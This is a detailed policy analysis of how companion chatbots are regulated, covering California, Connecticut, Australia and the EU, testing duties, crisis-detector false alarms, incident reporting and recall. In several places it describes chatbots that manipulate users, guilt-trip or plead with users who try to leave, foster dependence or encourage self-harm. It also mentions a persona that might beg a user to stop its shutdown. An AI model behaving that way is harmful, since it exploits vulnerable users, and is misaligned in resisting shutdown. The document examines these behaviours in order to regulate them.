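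Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If Product A had 2,000 users under 18 in California and a court ruled that a missing assessment affected them all, the maximum penalty for negligence would be $10 million. Families can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, default settings and some other safeguards, but not over a missing or careless risk assessment.

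Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions, which CalMatters published alongside the final text, required an assessment every year and imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to children. Under the final law, an operator that released its chatbot before July 2027 and never substantially modified it would need no assessment. The assessment also covers only children.

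### Whether a new model is a substantial modification

Adam's Law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The definition does not mention replacing the underlying model, but a replacement will usually meet it, because models can differ materially in how safe they are for children. When researchers gave different models the same characters in the CompanionSafe test, the failure rate at seven turns ranged from 5 to 58 per cent.

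Smaller changes can matter too. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a new instruction about self-harm just before the model's launch. If such a change affected how the chatbot handled a crisis, it would be a material change in performance, even though the model and the app stayed the same.

An operator often cannot tell whether a change is material until it has run the tests that a material change would require. Standard tests of ability are not enough, since they missed the errors in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models. A drafter could solve this by presuming that any change to the model, the persona or the memory is material. An operator could rebut the presumption by running a short, fixed set of tests and showing that the results had not changed.

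The operator's own risk assessment also determines whether it needs an extra audit. Once audits apply to an operator, it must have one before releasing any substantial modification that it assesses as riskier for children. An operator that wants to release quickly therefore has a strong reason to find no increase in risk.

When an operator rents its model, the supplier may update the model without warning. Adam's Law requires an assessment "before" the operator makes the modified chatbot available, which is impossible if the operator learns of the change afterwards. A court might still hold the operator responsible, or might decide that the law covers only changes the operator chose to make. The operator can avoid this uncertainty by renting a fixed version and moving to a new one only after testing it. Product A's operator does not have this problem, because the model file it downloaded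 cannot change without its knowledge.

After a model is replaced, the developer and the operator each have part of the information needed to assess the new one. The developer knows what it changed in training and which of its own test results got worse. The operator has its persona and may have kept conversations that went wrong with the old model, which it can try again on the new one. Adam's Law places the whole duty on the operator and gives it no right to the developer's results. An operator that rents its model could ask for those results in its contract, but Product A's operator could not.

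### Connecticut's industry standards

Connecticut's rules for companion chatbots begin on 1 January 2027. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) bars an operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18 from offering a companion without measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" and prevent the chatbot from behaving in listed ways. These include encouraging self-harm, engaging in romantic or sexual interaction, discouraging a child from seeking help, and simulating distress or guilt when a child wants to leave.

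An earlier version was much stricter. It would have barred operators from offering minors a companion "capable of" the listed behaviour, according to an April summary by the legislature's research office, OLR (2026). Tobey and colleagues still describe the law as a ban on companions that are foreseeably capable of it, but the enacted provision does not use those words. They also group Connecticut with states whose definitions do not require a lasting relationship, whereas the enacted definition covers only chatbots that can sustain one.

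A ban based on capability would have been severe because no finite number of clean conversations can prove that a chatbot is incapable of flattering a child or encouraging self-harm. Product B's operator could run a million conversations without a failure and still be unable to rule out a failure rate of three in a million. Read literally, the ban would have kept every chatbot built on a general-purpose model away from minors. Legislators who want that result could achieve it more clearly with an age limit.

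The enacted rule has the opposite weakness, because the law does not say what the industry standard is. If most companies test only single replies, an operator that does the same could claim to meet it. But the standard could rise as companies improve, while a fixed list of tests would stay the same. The law also forbids output that fosters "inappropriate emotional dependence". *SB 5 in Five*, a commentary by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the law does not define this phrase, so testers would have to decide when ordinary fondness becomes inappropriate dependence.

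The law expressly excludes a company that provides a model to others, as long as the company does not "solely determine" the model's use, interface or setting. This clearly excludes the developer of Product A's model. It might also exclude a supplier that helped to design a companion app, since that supplier did not make the design decisions alone. Connecticut's operators therefore have to meet an industry standard without any right to learn how the model performed in testing.

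### Risk levels in the Australian code

In Australia, industry wrote the online safety code for designated internet services, and a regulator had to approve it. The code matches a service's measures to its level of risk and applies until the Digital Duty of Care replaces it. According to Fraser and colleagues, the provider of a generative AI service must assess the risk that the service will produce restricted material, including sexually explicit content, instructions for violence and material about self-harm.

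If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages, control access and monitor how well these measures work. If the risk is medium, the provider must either restrict access by age or build safeguards against restricted material and regularly test and update them. Breaking the code can cost up to A$49.9 million.

Sorting services in this way avoids requiring the provider of a recipe assistant to do as much work as the provider of an erotic role-play app. But each provider assesses its own service's risk, and the duties at a lower risk level cost less to meet. A provider could choose a few easy test conversations and rate its app medium-risk, unless the regulator specified how to test.

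The measures for high-risk services also protect children much better than adults, because an operator can keep children out of a dangerous chatbot without making it safer for adults. But a medium-risk provider that chooses safeguards over age limits has to make the product itself safer.

The code measures the risk of harmful content, which is only part of the danger from a companion chatbot. A companion that refuses all sexual requests and responds well to talk of suicide, but pleads with users whenever they try to leave, might rank as fairly low-risk under the code. To cover that behaviour, the assessment would need to test the chatbot's relationship with users, for example by checking for the behaviours listed in Connecticut's and California's laws.

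### Who should run each test

The table assigns each test to the company that can run it and act on the result. Where it lists "both", the two companies test different things.

| Test before release | Who runs it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for dangerous information, open or disguised | Both | The developer can fix the model for every app; the operator must check that fine-tuning has not undone the fix |
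| Agreement with delusions and other false beliefs | Both | Training can create the tendency, and a warm persona can make it worse |
| Response to open and hinted suicidal thoughts | Both | The model has to recognise the danger; the app has to supply the right hotline or alert |
| The same message early and late in a long conversation | Both | The weakness begins in the model, but the operator decides how long conversations can run |
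| A sample version trained for warmth | Developer | It can warn every app maker before it publishes the model |
| The app's own persona and instructions | Operator | Nobody else has them |
| Memory over simulated weeks or months | Operator | It decides what the app stores and when the chatbot uses it |
| Notifications and unprompted messages | Operator | They are part of the app, not the model |
| Safety controls, tried by children and parents | Operator | It designs the controls and can reach the users |
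| Comparison of an old model with its replacement | Both | The developer knows what changed; the operator knows what went wrong before |

The operator can run most of its tests with little effort once it has a set of simulated users. The developer's list of tests is short enough for a company that gives its model away to complete, since it can run every test before publication without knowing who will download the file.

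Even with this division, a company may test the model without the persona. The developer's results would then describe a plain assistant that none of Product A's users will use. This mistake is easy to make because the developer's report looks thorough and arrives before the operator has written its own tests.

Tests of companion chatbots should include some conversations as long as the app allows, because users may exchange hundreds of messages a day. Testing only single replies is another mistake, and companies have an incentive to make it because single replies are quick to score and easy to compare.

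Each company may also rely on the other to do the testing. Product A's operator could write in its risk assessment that the developer had tested the model's crisis responses, while the developer could state in its documentation that app makers must test for their own purposes. Both statements might be true even if nobody had tested how the affectionate character answers a suicidal teenager.

A drafter can prevent this by making the operator responsible for every test of the finished app, while letting it use the developer's results as a starting point. The operator would have to confirm that the results came from the same version of the model, then repeat a sample of the tests with its own persona. If the developer reported a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and the operator found nine failures in 300 conversations, or 3 per cent, the operator's persona or fine-tuning would probably have made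 the model less safe.

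## Assigning monitoring, reporting and recall after release

Simulated users cannot show how real people will change over months of talking to a chatbot, so someone has to monitor those changes after release. The companies involved differ greatly in what they can see.

### What each company can see

The operator sees the most because it holds the accounts, which show how old users say they are, how often they return and what they have written. Sometimes nobody else has this information. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

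An operator can also connect warning signs that look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes when a conversation suggests serious danger. ChatGPT can use them in later chats. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the rate of safe responses on suicide and self-harm rose by 39 per cent. The company did not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 50 to about 70 per cent or from 70 to about 97.

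A developer that runs the model on its own servers sees less than the product's operator does. Suppose Product A's operator rented its model instead of downloading it. The developer would normally receive the system prompt and the conversation so far with each request, and could run a detector on that text. But requests from all 400,000 users would arrive under one customer's account, often without a name or an age. The developer might not know that a user joking about death on Tuesday had given away her dog on Sunday, and it would have no way to contact her. Some suppliers also agree to delete business customers' requests immediately, which protects privacy but makes it harder to investigate later.

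But that developer can see patterns across its customers. If unsafe replies rise in 30 companion apps the day after a model update, the update is probably to blame. Each operator would see only its own app and might blame the app's persona.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use the copies they download. The developer knows roughly how many times people have downloaded the model and can read public complaints. A law could require the developer to publish an address for safety reports and to pass on serious ones, but not to monitor conversations it never receives.

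In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) asks whether companies that deploy a chatbot should have to report to its developer, because only the deployer can see some effects. Her example is a school whose pupils treat an AI tutor as a companion. Without such a duty, the developer of the model behind Product A would have no reliable way to learn of a fault.

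### Crisis protocols in the state laws

The twelve state companion laws that Tobey and colleagues compared all require operators to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. Having a protocol for this is usually a condition of offering the chatbot. Under SB 243, for example, an operator without one must stop its chatbot from talking to users. Several states extend the protocol to other emergencies, such as eating disorders or violence towards others.

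Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a stronger response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps talking about suicide after receiving crisis resources. This is sensible because showing the same hotline number repeatedly is unlikely to help.

Tobey and colleagues found only one other reference to clinical practice, Hawaii's requirement to measure suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based methods". California's SB 243 contains the same phrase but does not specify how many cases a method must catch or how many false alarms are acceptable, so two operators could comply using very different detectors.

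These protocols deal with emergencies, so a user who slowly gives up her friends for a chatbot may never trigger one. To look for dependence, an operator could switch on long-term memory for a random half of new adult users, then compare the two groups' hours of use and signs of distress after three months. Random assignment can separate the effect of a chatbot from the loneliness that leads people to it, which surveys cannot do. The operator would need users' consent and a rule for stopping early if one group did worse.

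### Why most flags are wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how many users are in danger. About 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week are estimated to have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05 per cent of messages to contain explicit or implicit signs.

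OpenAI warned that the estimate might change materially as its methods and users changed. Its February and May 2026 updates on the subject gave no new rate, but the February one, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the rate had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

The earlier estimates of 600 Product A users a month and 750,000 Product B users a week use this 0.15 per cent rate. The Product A estimate may be too low even if its users resemble ChatGPT's, because a weekly rate misses people who show signs only in other weeks of the month.

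Suppose each operator has a detector that catches 95 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Because everyone else outnumbers these users by 666 to 1, about seven in every eight flags would be wrong.

| | Product A, in a month | Product B, in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs | 600 | 750,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 570 | 712,500 |
| Missed | 30 | 37,500 |
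| Other users | 399,400 | 499,250,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 3,994 | 4,992,500 |
| All flags | 4,564 | 5,705,000 |

Only about one flag in eight is correct for either product. In general, if a share *p* of users are in danger, and the detector catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

Share of flags that are correct = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

With the figures above, this is 0.001425 ÷ 0.01141, or 12.5 per cent. The formula does not include the number of users, so a larger product has the same proportion of false alarms but far more of them. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

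#### Human review

Suppose a trained reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged user. Product A's operator would need about 380 hours of review a month, or two to three full-time staff. Product B's operator would need almost 12,000 people working 40 hours a week. It could reduce the work with a stricter detector, or with a second automated check on everyone the first one flags:

| Product B's detector | Flags a week | Share correct | Users missed | Reviewers needed |
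|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 5.7 million | 12% | 37,500 | 11,900 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1.1 million | 55% | 150,000 | 2,300 |
| The first detector, then a check that keeps 90% of its correct flags and 5% of its wrong ones | 890,000 | 72% | 109,000 | 1,900 |

The stricter detector needs over 9,000 fewer reviewers but misses four times as many people. The second check does better under these assumptions, but in practice it may make the same mistakes as the first.

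An operator can require different levels of evidence for different responses to a flag. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it is only briefly annoying, so the sensitive detector is suitable for that. Contacting a relative or the police can do real damage if the flag is wrong, so it should require much stronger evidence. OpenAI's system for adults roughly follows this approach. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, after an automated flag, ChatGPT first encourages the user to contact an adult they chose in advance. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation before anyone notifies that contact.

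Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. A law that requires human review should therefore also set a time limit, because even a careful review may be useless three days after a suicidal message.

#### Privacy

With the first detector and full human review, employees of Product B's operator would read the private conversations of almost 5 million people a week who had shown no sign of suicidal intent. Some of those people would have written fiction, asked about a bereavement or made a bad joke. If users know that strangers may read what they write, some will stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, including people who have told nobody else.

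An operator can limit this harm by showing reviewers only the relevant passage and hiding the user's name until someone decides to act. Short safety notes that expire are also less intrusive than a permanent record, but they can still be wrong. OpenAI's summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its own tests, and a false note that a user once planned suicide could affect how the chatbot responds to her for weeks.

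### How well language models judge companion conversations

The 95 and 1 per cent in the example are assumptions. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested how well language models do this kind of work. They collected 43,851 excerpts of Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. They used six models to pick out the potentially unsafe ones and kept 2,123 for a human annotator to label. The annotator put each conversation into one of eight categories of harm, such as self-harm, manipulation or sexual behaviour, or into a ninth for harmless conversations. Twenty models then sorted the same conversations.

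The best model, GPT-4o, chose the right category 86 per cent of the time, and the worst, a small version of Llama 3, did so 26 per cent of the time. Larger models generally did better, but letting a model reason before answering did not consistently help.

False alarms varied even more. Mistral Medium 3 labelled 417 of 465 harmless conversations (90 per cent) as harmful, and GPT-5.4 mislabelled 26 per cent. The lowest rate, 3 per cent, came from a small Qwen model that put only about half of all the conversations in the right category. A low false-alarm rate is poor evidence of a good detector, because a model can achieve it by calling most conversations harmless.

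For self-harm and suicide, 17 of the 20 models had a precision below 80 per cent, so more than a fifth of the conversations they put in that category did not belong there. All 20 fell below 80 per cent for manipulation, which is a serious weakness for monitoring companion chatbots, whose worst behaviour may be making users feel guilty or pressured rather than producing explicit content.

These rates should not go directly into the calculation for Product B. Ren and colleagues chose conversations on which the screening models disagreed, and a detector would make fewer mistakes on questions about recipes. Only one person labelled the conversations and then revised the labels after seeing the models' answers, which may have made the models look better. The study does not report what share of the self-harm conversations each model caught, the figure an operator choosing a crisis detector would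 most want to know.

The study does show that a regulator learns very little from an operator's statement that it uses an AI model to monitor conversations. A drafter could require operators to test their detector on a sample of their own conversations and report both its misses and its false alarms. The sample would have to include conversations the detector did not flag, because otherwise the operator would never find the people it missed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that when ChatGPT failed to block dangerous content, it was usually because the classifier had underestimated the content's severity.

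### Which reports would include a death

#### SB 243's yearly report

SB 243's annual reports on crisis referrals and suicide-prevention procedures begin on 1 July 2027. They go to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from them.

The California Legislature specified that a report "shall include only" the listed information. This protects users' privacy, but it also excludes deaths, the number of users and the detector's error rate. The number of referrals is hard to interpret without these figures. If Product B's operator sent a referral for every flag, the first detector in the table above would produce five times as many referrals as the stricter one, from the same users. A rise from one year to the next could mean that more users were suicidal, that the detector caught more of them, or that it raised more false alarms.

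Figures that companies publish voluntarily can have the same problem. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a post about violence, said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown. Nobody outside the company can tell from that total whether it made too many referrals or too few.

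#### What Adam's Law requires after a death

Adam's Law goes further for children. From July 2027, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed must notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Families suing over a death will therefore have evidence that an operator might otherwise have deleted.

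The wording is ambiguous. According to the text in GovBuddy, the duty applies when the operator knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations". "Based on" could describe how the child came to harm or how the operator found out. If it describes how the operator found out, the duty would seldom apply to a death, since a child who has died sends no more messages. An operator that learned of the death from a newspaper could then argue that it had no duty to keep the records.

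The law is weaker before any harm occurs than its sponsors suggested. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the California State Senate, describes a requirement to notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The final text requires "at least one" of two actions, so an operator can instead connect the child directly to a crisis line. This option helps a child whose parent is the danger, but an operator may choose the crisis line for every child because it is simpler.

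Anyone, such as a teacher or a friend, must be able to report a risk to a child directly to the operator. The attorney general must open a separate channel for complaints by the start of 2028. But no provision requires the operator to tell the state, or the model's developer, that a child has died.

#### Incident reports under the model laws

The EU's incident rules for models with systemic risk cover even a single death, and the Code of Practice gives the developer 10 days from learning of its model's involvement to make a first report. These rules could therefore cover a suicide linked to Product B, but not one linked to Product A, because Product A's model falls below the compute threshold.

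California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death caused by a developer losing control of a model or by someone tampering with or stealing its parameters, and some ways a model may deceive its developer. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not ordinarily fit any of these descriptions.

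| Law | Who acts | Would it produce an official report of one suicide? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Operator | No; it counts referrals |
| Adam's Law | Operator | No; the operator notifies a parent and keeps the records |
| EU AI Act, rules on models with systemic risk | Model developer | Yes, if the model's involvement led to the death |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Model developer | Almost certainly not |

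Even under the EU rules, a developer has to decide whether its model led to the death. On the earlier figures, about 45,000 of Product B's users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. Reporting every user's death would overwhelm the regulator, but a developer that waited for proof that its model caused a death would report almost nothing.

Drug regulation offers a way around this. American drug companies must report serious unexpected reactions to their products whether or not they believe the drug was the cause, and regulators then look for patterns. A companion law could similarly require an operator to report any suicide it learns of by a user who had discussed suicide with the chatbot in the previous 30 days. Many of these suicides would be unrelated to the chatbot, but a regulator could compare the rates of reported suicides between products, or before and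 after an update.

The operator still has to find out about the death. Fraser and colleagues believe that such deaths are under-reported because coroners and clinicians rarely record whether someone had been using a chatbot. Adding that question to a coroner's standard form would take little effort, and the information wouldn't depend on any company's willingness to look for it.

### The Brookings proposal for approval and recall

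Bernstein argues that companion chatbots are a public health problem and that governments should regulate them somewhat like medicines. American law treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. She would base the test on impact instead of intent, so a chatbot could need approval because of its effect on health. Her proposal covers companion features in general assistants such as ChatGPT, so Product B's operator could not avoid regulation by calling its product a work tool.

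Her system would have these parts:

- Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot keeps within safety limits, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships.
- After launch, it would have to report harmful effects and changes in how people use the product, such as longer hours.
- A regulator could order a recall, and the company could bring the product back once it met the standard.

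The regulator might be the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body. Bernstein considers recall the most urgent power because many companion chatbots are already on the market. She expects regulators to use it rarely. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are formally voluntary, but companies carry them out partly because they know the government could force them to.

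The case for recall is stronger than the case for approval. A company can test safety limits before launch, but showing that a chatbot will not displace friendships over two years would take a two-year trial, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. Unlike a pill, a chatbot may change every few weeks after approval, so the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new application. If it reviewed too many, it might delay safety fixes.

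Bernstein argues for continued monitoring on the related ground that AI systems modify themselves by learning from the data they receive. This is misleading for most chatbots, whose parameters stay fixed until a company changes them. But companies change them often, and a chatbot with memory may treat a user differently as it stores more about them, so Bernstein is still right that monitoring should continue.

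A limited release could replace some of the proof that approval would require. Product B's operator might offer a new companion feature to 100,000 consenting adults for three months, and expand it only if hours of use and signs of dependence stayed below agreed levels. This would limit the number of people exposed while the company learned about the feature's effects, but it wouldn't detect harm that takes years to appear.

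Companies may object that monitoring and reporting would be a bureaucratic burden. Bernstein replies that they already collect this information for advertising and training, so the question is whether they must share it. The reply is convincing for hours of use but much less so for harm, because usage records do not show harms such as users losing their friends.

### What a regulator can recall at each layer

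Carmakers now fix some defects by sending new software to the car, and Bernstein points out that a chatbot suits the same method. The operator can change or disable a harmful feature without asking users to do anything. How well this works depends on what the regulator wants to withdraw:

| What to withdraw | Who can do it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A feature, such as unprompted messages | Operator, often within hours | Similar features in other apps |
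| A whole product | Operator; app stores can stop new downloads | Website versions and copies already installed |
| A model on the developer's servers | Developer, within hours or days | Apps that switch to another faulty model |
| A downloaded model | Each company or person with a copy | Any copy whose owner ignores the recall |

Withdrawing a feature is usually the best first step, because it removes the danger and leaves the rest of the service running. If Product A's operator uses notifications to plead with users to return, the regulator can order it to stop sending them and let the app stay open.

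Shutting down a whole product is harder if its operator is abroad. Bernstein would have Apple and Google remove rule-breaking apps from their American stores, and suggests putting similar pressure on operators through payment companies. Determined users could still open the product's website, but both measures would make it much harder for the operator to find customers and earn money.

A developer can replace a model on its own servers for every customer at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. This is the most powerful kind of recall but the least precise. If 200 companion apps and 5,000 other businesses used the same model, withdrawing it would interrupt all of them, including unrelated products such as software that summarises contracts. A regulator could instead order the developer to stop serving that version to companion apps, provided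 the developer knew which customers ran them.

A recall cannot retrieve a downloaded model, so for Product A the regulator has to forbid operators of companion apps from running the faulty version after a certain date. Operators would need to record which model they started from, because fine-tuning changes the file and a simple comparison with the recalled model would not find a match. The regulator would still be unable to reach people who run a companion on their own computers.

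### When a recall takes away someone's companion

Unlike recalling a toaster, recalling a companion chatbot may cause its users grief. Bernstein notes that adults in intimate relationships with AI companions have been greatly distressed when a new version changed the companion's personality. In February 2023, Replika's operator removed erotic role-play, and many users described the change as losing a partner. Moderators of a Reddit forum for users posted suicide-prevention resources. The following month, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

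A recall may most affect the people a regulator most wants to protect. If Product A closed overnight, about 600 of that month's users would, at OpenAI's rate, have recently shown signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them might have confided in nobody else.

Bernstein treats this distress as a reason to act early, since more people will become attached the longer a harmful design stays on the market. This is a good argument for stopping a new feature quickly, but it does not settle what to do about a companion someone has talked to every night for three years.

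A recall order could require the operator to plan for these users. If the danger is not immediate, the operator could give 30 days' notice, explain the change plainly and let people save their conversations. It should keep its crisis detector and reviewers working throughout, and check whether users show more signs of distress after the change. It should also test how the chatbot says goodbye, because a persona written to adore the user might beg her to stop the shutdown.

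If a chatbot is encouraging suicide, the operator should disable that behaviour at once rather than wait 30 days, even if this abruptly changes the companion's character. It should also offer affected users a human contact. If the operator cannot separate the dangerous behaviour from the rest of the persona, it should suspend the persona and provide a plain assistant instead, with an explanation and a direct link to a crisis line.
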